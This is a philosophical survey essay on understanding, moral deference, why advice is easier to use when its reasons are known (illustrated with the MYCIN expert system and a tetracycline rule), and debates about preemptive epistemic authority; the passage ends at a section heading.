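Paulina Sliwa has a simpler account. In a passage that Sullivan quotes, she argues that the father understands better than his daughter why the house burned down because he knows more about why it did. She allows that the girl understands it a little. On this view, passing understanding on poses no special difficulty. The father can keep talking about current, heat, worn insulation and dry timber until his daughter knows enough.

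Sullivan disputes the idea that understanding resembles a practical skill. She checks whether the daughter has each of Hills's six abilities. The girl can follow the explanation about the batteries and give it in her own words, perhaps by telling a friend that nine-volt batteries are made differently from the ones in TV controllers and sometimes spark. If the friend asks why the difference matters, the girl can't answer. But she has answered one why-question, and to do so she only had to understand some sentences and form new ones, as she would to say whether matches caused the fire.

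Sullivan admits that drawing a conclusion takes more judgement, but so does much ordinary knowledge, such as a detective's knowledge that a source is trustworthy. She contrasts both with making a vase. A person can't learn to centre clay on a potter's wheel from videos alone, because they have to learn how it feels in their hands. But someone who has never touched clay can understand why the potter has to centre it. Sullivan concludes that understanding involves the same kind of abilities as knowledge, but leaves open whether understanding is itself a form of knowledge.

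Sullivan's argument is weakest on Hills's requirement that a person who understands why something is so can draw similar conclusions in similar cases. Sullivan says that this ability comes with knowledge anyway, since a person who knows something would also have got it right if the circumstances had been slightly different. That is true of the daughter, but only because her father would have told her if a candle had caused the fire, and she would have believed him. Her belief is reliable in that sense, but it doesn't help her say whether a candle, or a different kind of battery, could start a fire next week.

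People who think that understanding is more than knowledge have to explain why telling the child more evidently helps her. If her father spends an hour describing how a worn wire gets hot, she will probably understand the fire by the end, though he won't have trained her in anything. They also have to say how well she must exercise the abilities they think understanding requires, since she can already follow an explanation with little detail and repeat it in her own words.

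A child with an excellent memory is a harder case for Sliwa's side. Suppose she memorizes fifty sentences about wiring and believes them all on her father's word. She may still have no answer to a question that none of them covers. Nobody taught her father the answer either, but he works it out when the question comes up. Sliwa could say that the child lacks a fifty-first piece of knowledge, but it is hard to describe the difference between her and her father without mentioning an ability, even if Sullivan is right that the ability is of a familiar kind.

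The answer makes some difference to what the doctor should do. If her patient lacks only knowledge, she should tell him more. If he lacks an ability, she would do better to ask him whether he can take the pills with yoghurt, and correct him if he is wrong. Her question would also be a better test than asking whether he understands, since people often feel they understand things when they don't.

### Taking a friend's word about right and wrong

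A patient who follows the rule about milk without understanding it loses very little, because the drug works just as well. Moral advice is a harder case, because many philosophers think something is missing when a person follows it without understanding why it is right, even if the adviser is right and he has good grounds for trusting her.

*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) retells an example from Hills. Eleanor likes meat but has begun to wonder whether it is right to eat it. Instead of thinking the question through, she talks to a friend she knows to be generally reliable, who tells her that eating meat is wrong. Eleanor believes her. Suppose she then gives up meat. Nobody would object if she relied on the same friend to tell her whether animals can suffer.

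It can be hard to find a reliable person to ask about a moral question, because moral experts have no accreditation and people disagree so much. Hills accepts that doubts about reliability may be part of the problem with asking. But they apply equally to Eleanor's own judgement, so they can't explain why it would have been better for her to make up her own mind.

Hills answers that Eleanor lacks understanding, which would help her judge other cases correctly. She has only a verdict on eating meat, so she would have to go back to her friend about leather shoes and mousetraps. Understanding also affects the moral worth of what she does, by which Hills means doing the right thing for the right reasons. Kant compared two shopkeepers who both give their customers the correct change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest. Hills adds someone who does so only because another person told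 him it was right. He may mean well, but he doesn't act on the reasons that make the action right, so in her view the action is right but lacks moral worth. In an earlier paper she concluded that adults have strong reasons not to take anyone else's word on moral questions, even an expert's.

According to Hills's summary, Robert Howell worries more about character. A person who gives money to the needy on a friend's word may feel no inclination to help them, and his new belief may be unconnected to his other beliefs. Hills replies that a belief he reached by intuition could be just as isolated. Taking a friend's word might even be the first step towards a more connected set of beliefs.

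Even someone with all six abilities may lack some understanding. Dishaw (2024), in *The Object of Moral Understanding*, imagines a hedge fund manager who is thinking of buying the rights to a medicine and raising its price enormously. He can explain why this would be wrong and tell whether it would still be wrong in slightly different situations, but he doesn't see its being wrong as a reason against it, and he concludes that he should go ahead. Dishaw argues that the manager lacks understanding, not just good motives, by comparing him with one who concludes that he shouldn't raise the price and then gives in to temptation. The second manager's only failing is in his motives, whereas the first has also missed what follows from the fact that something is wrong.

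Sliwa objects in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* (2017) that Hills's list cannot account for the importance of first-hand experience. Someone who was bullied, for example, might understand what is wrong with bullying better than a more articulate person who has only read about it. If so, a visit to a slaughterhouse might still teach Eleanor something even after her friend had given her a complete set of reasons about eating meat.

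### Peter and other people who defer

In 1999, Karen Jones described a case in which deference seems plainly right. Peter is committed to opposing sexism and racism but isn't good at recognizing them. He can pick out flagrant examples, and sometimes subtler ones once somebody has explained them, but he is bad at applying the words to new cases. The women he lives with say some men who want to join the household are sexist. Peter can't see the women's reasons, or can't see them as evidence. Jones thinks he should take the women's word for it.

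Peter lacks one of the abilities on Hills's list, drawing similar conclusions in similar cases, and this is why he should defer. If he waited until he understood, he might help to let in several sexist housemates. Hills describes wide agreement that some adults should trust moral testimony if, like Peter, they have good reason to think their own judgement is too biased or flawed.

Eric Wiland (1999), reviewing Jones's paper, objected that she had not distinguished moral testimony from moral advice. In *Reply to Wiland*, Jones (1999) agreed that she hadn't, and classed Peter's case as testimony because the women tell him what the men are like and not what to do. Jones and Schroeter (2014) later argue that when people refuse even limited deference and also trust themselves too much, they put at risk their ability to think a problem through together.

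Sliwa thinks that people defer on moral questions all the time and that nobody finds it strange. In one of her examples, Tom and Sara are planning a wedding and ask a friend whether it would be fair to ask his wealthier parents to pay more than hers. They stand to gain from one of the answers, so further thought might only help them talk themselves into it. The friend's judgement is useful because it ends their own deliberation. Other people may also have had more practice at making moral judgements. Sliwa compares spotting unfairness to reading X-rays, which doctors learn by looking at many of them, and suggests that someone who grew up with many siblings may be better at spotting unfairness.

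Sliwa explains the troubling cases in other ways. In one, a man sees a drowning child and phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his expensive suit to save her. His need to ask is alarming, but since he doesn't know, he had better listen to the answer. Other people defer so that they will have somebody to blame. Eleanor's mistake, she thinks, is to settle a controversial question by asking one person, when another friend, just as reliable in general, might have told her the opposite. Someone who owns a painting that may be a Monet would make the same mistake by believing one of two experts who disagree about it, so the mistake isn't specific to moral questions.

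This is a fair criticism of Hills's example, since a friend who is reliable in general may not be reliable about meat. But the example is easy to repair. If the friend had an excellent record on exactly this sort of question, and Eleanor knew it, she still couldn't say what is wrong with eating meat, and many people would still think she ought to find out. Max Lewis (2020) argues more generally that explanations like Sliwa's, which trace the unease to something other than moral deference, can't account for all the troubling cases, even in combination.

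In *Moral Deference* (2014), David Enoch defends deference by asking what people should do when they are unsure what is right. He argues that, other things being equal, they have a duty to minimize their risk of acting wrongly. Suppose that Eleanor gets questions like this right six times in ten, and her friend nine times in ten. Eleanor would run a 40% risk of acting wrongly if she relied on her own judgement, compared with 10% if she deferred to her friend. Enoch thinks deferring in such a case can be admirable, and even morally required.

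Enoch agrees that there is still something "fishy" about moral testimony. He thinks this is because moral judgements are often tied to emotions, which respond to the particular things that are good or bad rather than to the bare idea that something is wrong. Eleanor's friend has given her a belief about meat but hardly anything to feel about the animals. Enoch adds that people are uneasy about any opaque evidence on moral questions, not only testimony. An instrument that fell whenever somebody was about to do wrong, as a barometer falls before a storm, would presumably bother them in the same way, however accurate it was.

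### Less than ideal, or wrong

It may be wrong for Eleanor to take her friend's word, or it may only be regrettable that she has to. Robert Howell distinguishes these possibilities in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* (2014). If someone can learn a moral truth by deferring, and couldn't learn it any other way without a substantial burden, perhaps he should almost always defer, since otherwise he is likely to do something impermissible. It could still have been better for him to reach the truth without deferring.

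By 2013 Hills took a similar view, writing that trusting moral testimony is typically less than ideal but not always unacceptable. She compares it to drinking. A temperate person stops after one glass of wine, but that doesn't mean everyone should try to do the same, because some people won't stop. Similarly, some people should practise judging moral questions for themselves, while others would do better to find someone who can tell them what to do.

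Given this concession, she and Enoch may disagree more about how much there is to regret than about what Eleanor should do. Jonathan Knutzen, in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, proposes that everyone always has a reason to think for themselves about moral questions, though other reasons can outweigh it. Even when they do, it makes sense to feel some unease about deferring, just as someone may owe an apology for a justified harm.

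Knutzen also thinks that philosophers have paid too much attention to how people form moral beliefs and too little to how they keep them. Suppose a man hears from a friend that it is wrong to hunt arctic foxes to extinction, and twenty years later still believes it only because the friend said so. Knutzen finds this disappointing, though nobody would mind if the man had relied on the same friend for twenty years about where the foxes live. We can expect only so much of the man, since he may be unable to reflect on why the hunting is wrong or may have more important moral goals to spend his time on. Knutzen thinks that even deferring to the friend in the first place was called for only if the matter was urgent, since otherwise the man could have waited and thought about it.

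Eleanor didn't understand why eating meat is wrong before she took her friend's word for it, so she loses no understanding by doing so. Knowing that there is a reason may make it easier for her to look for it. If she stops eating meat on Monday because her friend says it is wrong, and asks why on Tuesday, even a critic of moral deference should have little to object to.

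## Why advice is easier to use when its reasons are known

The doctor told her patient not to take his tetracycline with milk. This could be bad advice for him even if everything she believes about the drug is true. Milk weakens a dose of the drug for anyone who takes it. But whether someone should follow advice also depends on his circumstances and what he wants, and the adviser may know little about either.

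Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), complained that people confuse counsel, his word for advice, with command, because both are phrased as "do this". Someone who gives a command offers no reason beyond his own will, while someone who gives counsel draws his reasons from the benefit to the person he is advising. In Hobbes's examples from the Bible, Jesus gives a command when he tells his disciples to untie an ass and bring it to him, and counsel when he tells a man to sell all he has, because the man will have treasure in heaven in return. The disciples can obey without knowing why he wants the ass, but the man needs to know about the treasure to decide whether it is worth giving up everything he owns.

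Hobbes argued that a person is not obliged to follow advice "because the hurt of not following it is his own". Since that person has to make the choice, Hobbes thought an adviser's job was to make the consequences plain to him. He objected to advisers who rely on the authority of books, which he called "witnesses of fact or of opinion" rather than arguments about what is good or evil. A doctor who answers "why?" with "It's in the guidelines" is relying on this kind of authority. Her answer may make her patient more confident that the advice is sound, but he won't learn from it what will happen if he ignores the advice.

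### The tetracycline rule

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on infections. Doctors answered questions about the patient, and the program identified the bacteria that were probably responsible and recommended drugs. It used hundreds of if-then rules that the researchers wrote with medical experts. It did well in several formal evaluations.

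William Clancey, a computer scientist, joined the project in January 1975. He recalled in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993) that by April he had written an essay about a single rule. He understood all the words in it but couldn't see why it was correct. The rule, "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline," became a central example in his report *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1982), which appeared as a journal article the next year.

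Clancey set out the reasoning behind it as a chain:

tetracycline in a young child → the drug binds in growing bones → the teeth discolour → an undesirable change to the body → don't give tetracycline.

The first step is the same chemistry that makes milk a problem, except that here the calcium is in a growing child's bones and teeth, and it holds the drug there. The permanent teeth may then be stained for life. The step after that isn't chemistry at all, since it depends on people not wanting black teeth. (This is the medicine of the early 1980s, and not a guide to prescribing now.)

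The experts had some excuse for leaving this out. When Clancey's team asked physicians to justify rules they followed, the physicians often couldn't, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they clearly weren't reporting steps they had consciously taken. The steps behind a rule hardly ever change from one patient to the next, so doctors don't need to go through them each time. A doctor who knows only the rule will treat an ordinary infection in an ordinary child as well as one who knows the chemistry.

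The rule is hard to remember without its reason, though. Clancey himself gives the age as eight in the 1982 report and as seven in the 1993 notes. A doctor who knows only the rule can't tell whether the difference matters. A doctor who also knows the reason can see that the number roughly marks the age by which the permanent teeth have mostly formed, and is unlikely to misremember it as eighteen.

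A false reason can still help people remember a fact. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* describes how medical students learned that low glucose in the fluid around the brain and spine points to bacterial meningitis rather than viral or fungal meningitis. Their teachers told them to think of bacteria eating the glucose. Biologists have since discredited that explanation, but it still works as a reminder. Using it to work out what to expect from another infection would be much riskier.

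A doctor who knows only the rule also can't extend it to new cases. A pregnant woman of thirty passes the age test, but a doctor who knew that the drug settles in growing bones and teeth would think about the baby. Hills's list includes this ability to draw similar conclusions from similar reasons.

Knowing when to break the rule is the hardest part of using it without its reason. Clancey points out that if a child has a life-threatening infection, the tetracycline won't kill him but the infection might, so the doctor may have to prescribe the drug and accept the stained teeth. Suppose the infection kills 10% of children on the best alternative and 4% on tetracycline. If the parents think death is at least a thousand times as bad as stained teeth, they should accept certain staining for any gain in survival above a tenth of a percentage point, and here the gain is six points. Nobody could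 make this calculation from the rule alone, because the experts could have written exactly the same rule if tetracycline stopped young children's hearts, and then a doctor who broke it might kill the child.

### What MYCIN printed when a doctor typed WHY

MYCIN's designers wanted it to give reasons. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues argued that both experts and people seeking advice would be more likely to accept a program that could explain its actions. Physicians surveyed at about that time said much the same. Whenever MYCIN asked a question, the doctor could type WHY instead of answering.

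In one consultation, the program asked whether a patient, J. Smith, was a "compromised host" (someone with weakened defences against infection). The doctor typed WHY. MYCIN replied that the answer would help determine whether Smith's immune system was suppressed. The doctor typed WHY again and learned that knowing this would help determine whether Smith had received corticosteroids. After a third WHY, MYCIN printed the rule it was trying to apply. Under this rule, if a patient with bacterial meningitis is receiving corticosteroids and the evidence about the organism is only circumstantial, there is some evidence for *E. coli* (weight 0.4) and for two other bacteria (weights 0.2 and 0.1).

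The doctor had asked "why?" three times and still didn't know what steroids have to do with *E. coli*. Steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body can start an infection, but MYCIN had no record of this. It answered each WHY by finding the rule that needed the information and the goal that the rule served, so repeating the question brought up more general goals but never a cause. Randall Davis, who developed the WHY facility, had already pointed out that the program did not contain the knowledge needed to answer any other kind of "why?"

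Clancey ran into the problem when he tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students through a program called GUIDON. He had expected straightforward engineering, but the rules didn't include their justifications, so he later spent many hours with the original authors working out what they had meant.

He also describes a small program that did better on 40 rules about bacterial meningitis. It related each rule to the usual course of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site, multiplies and causes symptoms. One rule linked alcoholism to meningitis caused by *Diplococcus*, a bacterium that lives in most people's mouths and throats. The program explained that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat get into the lungs and also weakens the patient's defences. The reader still had to know that the bacteria could travel through the blood from the lungs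 to the lining of the brain.

Any explanation has to stop somewhere. Clancey notes that a full account of the tetracycline rule would soon get into the theory of chemical bonds, and he thinks people are generally satisfied once an explanation reaches something familiar, such as stained teeth. He seems right about what satisfies people, but someone who has to act on the advice needs to know the steps at which his own case might be different. Those include the danger of the infection and how much the family minds about teeth, but not the chemical bonds, which work the same way in every child.

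Looking back in 1993, Clancey compared the people who built such systems to priests who wrote down the experts' word and passed it to users "as commandments to live by", turning counsel into command, in Hobbes's terms.

### Exceptions the adviser didn't foresee

Clancey says that several years before he wrote the article, a form of meningitis caused by the fungus *Coccidioides* turned up unexpectedly in the San Francisco Bay Area. People normally caught the fungus by going to the San Joaquin Valley, where it lives, but these patients hadn't been there. Newspapers reported that freak winds from the south-east had carried it to them. A doctor who knew only to suspect the disease in people who had visited the valley would have ruled it out, but one who knew why the visit mattered could see that the fungus might also have come to the patient.

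An adviser can often spare the patient such reasoning by asking about everything relevant and then fitting her advice to his case. But she has to know what to ask, and he has to recognize that he has something to report. When the doctor asks the man with the tetracycline whether he takes any other medicines, he may say no because he doesn't think of his chalk-based antacid as a medicine. If she tells him that calcium is the problem, he can check the packet himself, and he can check a new packet six months later when she isn't there to ask.

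Reasons are less useful when the hearer knows too little to apply them, or applies them too confidently, as the patient would if he assumed that his reason also applied to doxycycline. Even then, a reason is useful if it leads him to ask another question and he doesn't treat it as the answer.

### When the adviser has a different aim

A surgeon recommends an operation to a woman of eighty. Patients like her live five years on average after the operation, compared with three and a half on drug treatment, and the surgeon knows these figures well. But the operation has a 40% chance of leaving her unable to live at home, compared with 5% for the drugs, and she cares more about her independence than about how long she lives. If she counts only the years she can expect to spend at home, the operation gives her three (60% of five) and the drugs give her about 3.3 (95% of three and a half), so by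 her own standard she should turn the operation down.

If the surgeon says only "I recommend the operation", the woman can't tell that the surgeon is aiming for the longest survival, which isn't what she wants most. Being surer that the surgeon is competent and honest wouldn't help her, because the surgeon is both. Even with proof that the operation gives the longest survival, the advice would still be wrong for her. If the surgeon says "I recommend it because you'll probably live longest that way", she can see the surgeon's aim and reply that something else matters more to her.

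Hobbes's first condition for a good counsellor was that his ends should not conflict with those of the person he advises. He was thinking mainly of advisers to the state who have interests of their own. The surgeon has no such interest. She wants what is good for her patient, but she has assumed that this means a longer life. That kind of mistake is harder to notice than bias, because nothing about her character or record would make anyone suspect it.

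The aims behind MYCIN's advice were just as hard to see. Clancey found that the weights in many of its rules, which looked like strengths of evidence, generally mixed probability with judgements of harm and benefit. An expert might give a bacterium a higher weight because it was likely, or because it would be dangerous to leave untreated. A doctor who saw "*E. coli* (.4)" couldn't tell how much of the number reflected likelihood and how much reflected danger. Wallis and Shortliffe add that MYCIN did not fit its explanations to the aims of the person asking.

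### When nobody can follow the advice

Sometimes a person accepts advice but can't follow it. One of MYCIN's rules, which Wallis and Shortliffe mention, recommended the antibiotic carbenicillin together with an aminoglycoside, an antibiotic from another family, for serious infections with the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The rule left out the reason for the pairing, which is that the drugs work better together than their separate effects would suggest. If the patient is allergic to carbenicillin, a doctor who knows only the rule might give the aminoglycoside alone. Knowing the reason would lead the doctor to look for another drug that strengthens the aminoglycoside in the same way.

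The man with the tetracycline may face a smaller version of this at breakfast, when he remembers his pill after finishing a bowl of cereal with milk. It is too late to follow the advice. If he knows only the rule, he might skip the dose, or take the pill at once because he thinks the damage is done. If he knows that the milk has to leave his stomach before the drug arrives, he will see that he should wait a couple of hours. Knowing the reason gives him some idea of how to choose among the options he has left.

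### What a stated reason commits the adviser to

The patient can apply the doctor's reason to an antacid because a reason normally covers more cases than the one that prompted it. Frederick Schauer builds an argument on this in *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009), a book on legal reasoning. A man who says he is carrying an umbrella because rain is forecast implies that he will carry one whenever rain is forecast. A physician who says she prescribed a statin because of high cholesterol implies a reason to prescribe one in every similar case, though other reasons may outweigh it.

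According to Schauer, people who give a reason commit themselves, at least by default, to following it later. If he tells a friend that he gives to Oxfam because it feeds starving children in Africa, he should not be surprised if the friend asks him to support another charity that does the same. He might reply that he has run out of money, or that the second charity differs in some way, but he owes the friend an answer. Schauer compares giving a reason to making a promise, because in both cases other people reasonably rely on what the speaker has said.

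When judges give a reason for a decision, they commit themselves to following it in many other cases. When the US Supreme Court struck down Connecticut's ban on contraceptives in 1965, its reason was the protection of privacy, and lawyers could then appeal to privacy in cases that had nothing to do with contraception. But the Court did not keep the commitment it made in 1948, when it refused to let courts enforce agreements that barred people from buying homes because of their race. It reasoned that private discrimination becomes an act of the state when the state's courts enforce it. That reasoning would also have applied to racial conditions in wills and to racially motivated complaints of trespass, but the Court was unwilling to go so far. Schauer says that critics who call a decision "unprincipled" typically mean that a court has given a reason it won't follow elsewhere.

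Such a commitment lets the hearer predict what the adviser would say about cases he hasn't raised, and challenge her if she later says something inconsistent. Once the woman of eighty has heard that the surgeon judges by length of survival, she also knows how to interpret the surgeon's next recommendation. But when a reason against something doesn't apply, a hearer should be careful about inferring that the thing is allowed. A doctor who withholds tetracycline from a child because of his teeth hasn't said that it is safe for every adult, since there may be other reasons against it.

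An adviser who gives reasons loses some freedom to decide later cases as they come. Schauer writes that a court that gives a reason is in effect committed to the outcomes of future cases whose details it can't anticipate, and the broader the reason, the less freedom it keeps. That is one explanation for why judges sometimes give narrow reasons or none. Another is that giving reasons takes time, and a trial judge who had to explain every "sustained" and "overruled" would bring the trial to a standstill. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, likewise observe that many judicial decisions come without detailed reasons, although one purpose of giving reasons is to constrain the judge's discretion.

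The comparison between doctors and judges has limits. A court that keeps to its reason in the next case helps to settle what the law is. But a doctor who says "calcium binds drugs of this kind" and then treats doxycycline exactly like tetracycline is wrong about doxycycline. Her commitment is to explain the difference when a patient notices it. She could avoid having to explain it by saying only "calcium binds this drug strongly", but then the patient would learn less about what to do with the next drug.

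### When the reasons add nothing

A traveller at a railway station asks a guard which platform the York train leaves from, and the guard says platform 4. The guard knows the traveller wants to get to York, and there is only one train to catch. If platform 4 is wrong, the traveller will see that from the sign and have time to walk back. He could ask why the train leaves from there, but the answer wouldn't help him catch it.

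The case depends on all of those details. If he travels every week, it may be worth learning that the northbound trains use the even-numbered platforms. If he wanted the cheapest train and the guard sent him to the fastest, he needs to know that she chose it for its speed. If the train is about to leave and there isn't another until morning, he can't test her advice without risking a night's wait. Being able to reverse a choice also helps only if the person can notice the mistake. The man who takes his pills with milk could change his habits at any meal, but he will see no sign at the table that he is getting less of the drug.

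Repeated choices don't always call for reasons, however. Hobbes says that when work has "infallible rules", such as those of geometry in building, no amount of experience can equal the advice of someone who has "learned or found out the rule". He treats the person who learned the rule as equal to the person who discovered it. A builder who knows that a triangle with sides of three, four and five metres has a right angle can mark out square corners all his life without being able to prove it. The rule works on every building site, and everyone uses it for the same purpose. The proof would help him only if a client wanted a corner that wasn't square.

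## Whether asking for reasons shows a lack of trust

When the Polish philosopher Joseph Bocheński was learning to fly, his instructor asked him to plan a long flight. After careful calculations, he decided to pass point A at 9,500 feet and go on to point B. The instructor, who knew the route by heart, called this nonsense. He said that 5,500 feet was high enough and that Bocheński should go via C and D instead. Bocheński asked why. The instructor didn't answer. He got into his plane and set off, and Bocheński eventually did the same. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, retells this story from a book Bocheński published in 1974.

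Bocheński had done his own calculations, so his question could easily have sounded like a refusal to give them up. If he had fully trusted the instructor about routes, it seems he would just have flown the one the instructor gave him. The patient who asks his doctor about milk could be suspected of the same lack of trust.

### When the authority's view replaces one's own

Linda Zagzebski, whose 2012 book on epistemic authority shaped much of the current debate, defends the preemption thesis, which would justify the suspicion. She holds that when a person recognizes someone as an authority on a question, the fact that the authority believes something "replaces my other reasons" for or against believing it. The patient may already have an opinion about milk, based on what his mother told him and how he felt the last time he took the pills. On Zagzebski's view, he needn't forget these considerations,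 but he shouldn't weigh them alongside the doctor's word.

Zagzebski took the idea of preemption from Joseph Raz's account of political authority. When the law tells people to drive on the left, a driver who would rather use the right doesn't weigh his preference against the law. Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, agrees with her about preemption but points out a difference. The law can create a duty to drive on the left, but a doctor can't create a good reason to think that milk weakens a drug. If the doctor has no good reason to think so, her word is misleading, however much the patient trusts her. So people who believe something on authority rely on there being reasons, even if they never hear them.

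The main argument for preemption is about track records. Suppose the patient answers yes-or-no questions about medicines correctly 70% of the time, the doctor does so 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Out of 100 questions, they will both be right on 63 and both be wrong on 3. They will disagree on the other 34, where she will be right on 27 and he will be right on 7. If he always follows her, he will make 10 mistakes. If he follows his own answer in half of the disagreements, he will make about 20. Each time he overrules her, he is more likely to add a mistake than to remove one, so he can match her record only by following her every time.

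Raz applied this argument to a decision about selling shares. Keren thinks it works there but not for beliefs. The owner has to sell the shares or keep them, and putting off the decision amounts to keeping them, but someone deciding what to believe can also suspend judgement. If the patient did that whenever he and the doctor disagreed, he would be wrong on only 3 questions in 100, fewer than she is. Croce, in *Expert-Oriented Abilities vs. Novice-Oriented Abilities*, replies that Keren underestimates how much the patient would lose. He would avoid 7 false beliefs but miss out on 27 true ones. That would make sense only if he thought a false belief nearly four times as bad as a true one is good, as he might if acting on a false one could kill him. Zagzebski herself replies that the doctor can suspend judgement too, and the patient can follow her.

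In all these calculations, the patient has only the doctor's answers to go on, so he can't tell which of the 34 disagreements are the 7 in which he is right. He might be able to tell if he heard her reasons, for example if they relied on something in his notes that he knew to be wrong. The track-record argument is about what he should do with her answer alone, and it gives him no reason not to ask for more.

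Grundmann defends preemption differently in *Preemptive Authority*. He argues that an expert has most likely considered whatever a layperson knows about the question and weighed it better than the layperson could. If the layperson adds his own evidence to her verdict, he will end up slightly more or less confident than she is, and the difference will most likely be a mistake. He may have counted the same evidence twice or weighed it wrongly. Grundmann restricts the argument to cases where the layperson has no reason to think that he knows something relevant that the expert doesn't, that she is relying on considerations from outside her field, or that the evidence allows more than one reasonable answer.

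In one of Grundmann's examples, a student on an introductory logic course thinks an argument is clearly invalid, but his instructor, who is in too much of a hurry to explain, tells him it is valid. Grundmann thinks the student should take her word for it, even if the argument still looks invalid to him. That seems right, but it would be odd if the student didn't want to know why the argument is valid, and even odder if the instructor took offence when he asked her at the next class.

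### Lowering one's guard

Keren's own case for preemption starts from what it is to trust someone. Parents who trust a babysitter, he says, take her trustworthiness as a reason not to install cameras throughout the house. In the same way, a hearer who trusts a speaker has a reason not to weigh the evidence, which is the usual precaution against a false belief.

Keren supports this by comparing two speakers. Trevor says "Trust me", and his listeners believe him without considering anything else. He can't then criticize them for not looking at all the evidence, because that would withdraw his invitation to trust him. Esther gives her listeners some very good evidence and doesn't ask for their trust. If they believe her conclusion on that evidence alone, she can consistently tell them that they should have looked further.

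By this standard, a patient who asks to see the clinical trials is monitoring the doctor, like parents who install a camera to watch a babysitter. Jäger objects that trust comes in degrees. A hearer can partly lower his guard, much as parents can trust a babysitter and still call home once during the evening.

### Giving one's word

Asking for evidence might also be a way of refusing something the speaker has offered. Richard Moran's *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) develops the idea that someone who tells another person something takes responsibility for its truth, and that this gives the hearer a different kind of reason from ordinary evidence. On this "assurance view", the patient shouldn't treat what his doctor tells him like a barometer reading, because she is giving him her word.

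Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, describes telling someone something as inviting them to trust you. Suppose a man obviously needs to know the time and a woman tells him it is noon, but he doesn't think her word gives him any reason to believe it. He has turned down her invitation, and she is entitled to feel slighted. A bystander who overheard her and was equally unmoved wouldn't necessarily be slighting her, because she wasn't talking to him. Nor would the man be slighting her if he had seen her bang her watch against a lamp-post, since he would be doubting only the watch. Similarly, a patient who asks about the evidence because he has heard that the laboratory mixes up its samples isn't doubting his doctor.

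On Hinchman's version of the assurance view, a patient who has the doctor's word can still ask her for reasons. Hinchman thinks that telling someone something also gives the listener a right that an eavesdropper doesn't have. If anyone challenges the listener about it, he can expect the speaker to produce a reason, and she has misled him if she can't. So when the patient's wife doubts the rule about milk, he can ask the doctor to justify it, because she accepted that responsibility when she told him.

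McMyler (2014), in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*, uses a similar contrast to argue against Zagzebski. Someone who copies a neighbour's gardening techniques may trust her judgement more than his own, but he isn't obeying her, because she hasn't told him to do anything. McMyler argues that, in the same way, a person has authority over other people's beliefs only if she tells them something, not just because they would do well to copy her beliefs. The neighbour presumably doesn't owe him an explanation either.

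A speaker can also decline to give her word. Hinchman imagines someone who says that philosophers discussed the liar paradox (the puzzle about sentences like "This sentence is false") earlier than her listener thinks. She adds "But don't take my word for it" and refers him to an ancient history of philosophy. She still asserts the claim, but she no longer asks him to trust her about it. The same is true of a doctor who says this and hands a patient a stack of trial reports. Some patients would prefer that, but they then have to judge the trials themselves.

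### What the hearer knows and the authority doesn't

Preemption is harder to defend when the hearer knows something the authority may have missed. Bocheński presumably had some reason for flying at 9,500 feet. Jäger thinks the story suggests that the instructor was unaware of his pupil's reasons and that they were good. If so, Bocheński would have been wrong to disregard them, and asking "Why?" was a sensible way to find out whether the instructor had considered them.

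Jan Constantin and Grundmann answer, in a paper that Jäger discusses, that an expert has authority only on questions where her methods are better than the layperson's. In their example, an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye, but a layperson who looks for it on a clear evening can't see it. His eyes are as good as hers, so the question no longer falls within her expertise, and he may weigh what he saw against her prediction. Jäger finds this odd, because the astronomer would also lose her authority if the layperson did see the comet. But she would lose less than he suggests, because she would still be the person to ask about when the comet will come back, even if she no longer had special authority on whether it was visible that evening.

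A more serious problem is that a hearer often can't tell, from the bare conclusion, whether the authority has considered what he knows. Katherine Dormandy argues that a hearer who already agrees with an authority has better support if he keeps his own reason. In symbols,

P(claim | authority's belief and own reason) > P(claim | authority's belief).

This is true in one of Croce's examples. A man who has lost his glasses hears a bird and thinks, from its song, that it is a red cardinal. His sister knows nothing about birdsong, but she looks at the bird and says it is one. Suppose he started at even odds, the song made him 80% sure, and his sister is right 95% of the time. Together, the song and her word should make him almost 99% sure. If he let her word replace the song, he would be only 95% sure.

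Defenders of preemption warn that a hearer who keeps his own reasons may count them twice. Suppose an ornithologist had identified the bird instead, and had taken the song into account. The song would already be part of her evidence, so it shouldn't make the man more confident than her verdict alone does. According to Jäger, Dormandy requires only that the two reasons are consistent and logically independent and don't make each other less likely. The ornithologist's belief and the song could meet all these conditions, and Dormandy's inequality would still fail.

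Jäger doubts that the charge of double counting can succeed. He argues that when an expert believes something partly because of the song, the man learns that she accepts the song as a good reason, which is different information from the song itself. That is true, but her credence already reflects how good a reason she thinks the song is, so this information adds nothing once the man has adopted her credence. He should therefore keep his own evidence when talking to his sister and set it aside when talking to the ornithologist. If he doesn't know which kind of source he has, he can ask her how she knows.

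### Authorities who don't deserve it

Jennifer Lackey objects that preemption protects bad authorities. People who grow up among terrorists or white supremacists may choose their authorities by the standards they learned there, and sincerely judge that following them is the best way to reach the truth. If they then let the authorities' word replace all their own reasons, as preemption requires, they have nothing left to correct it with. Jäger replies that racists aren't really authorities, since they aren't better placed to know the truth. He concedes that this doesn't help with the practical problem that people often pick the wrong authorities.

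Suppose a doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of his life. Grundmann thinks her word replaces the patient's medical reasons but not his other reasons, which still give him some protection. He can notice that other doctors disagree, that she has contradicted herself, or that her advice conflicts with what other fields have established. Jäger answers that a thoroughly corrupt community may have no dissenting authorities and no contradictions to find.

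Lackey also asks how an authority's claim could seem crazy to someone who has let it replace their own reasons. Grundmann says that the replaced reasons lose their weight but don't disappear. They can still make a claim look false, just as two lines in an optical illusion still look unequal to someone who has measured them. If so, even a fully deferential hearer would have something to ask about. The logic student, for example, accepts that the argument is valid, but it still looks invalid to him and he would like to know why.

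### Authorities who teach

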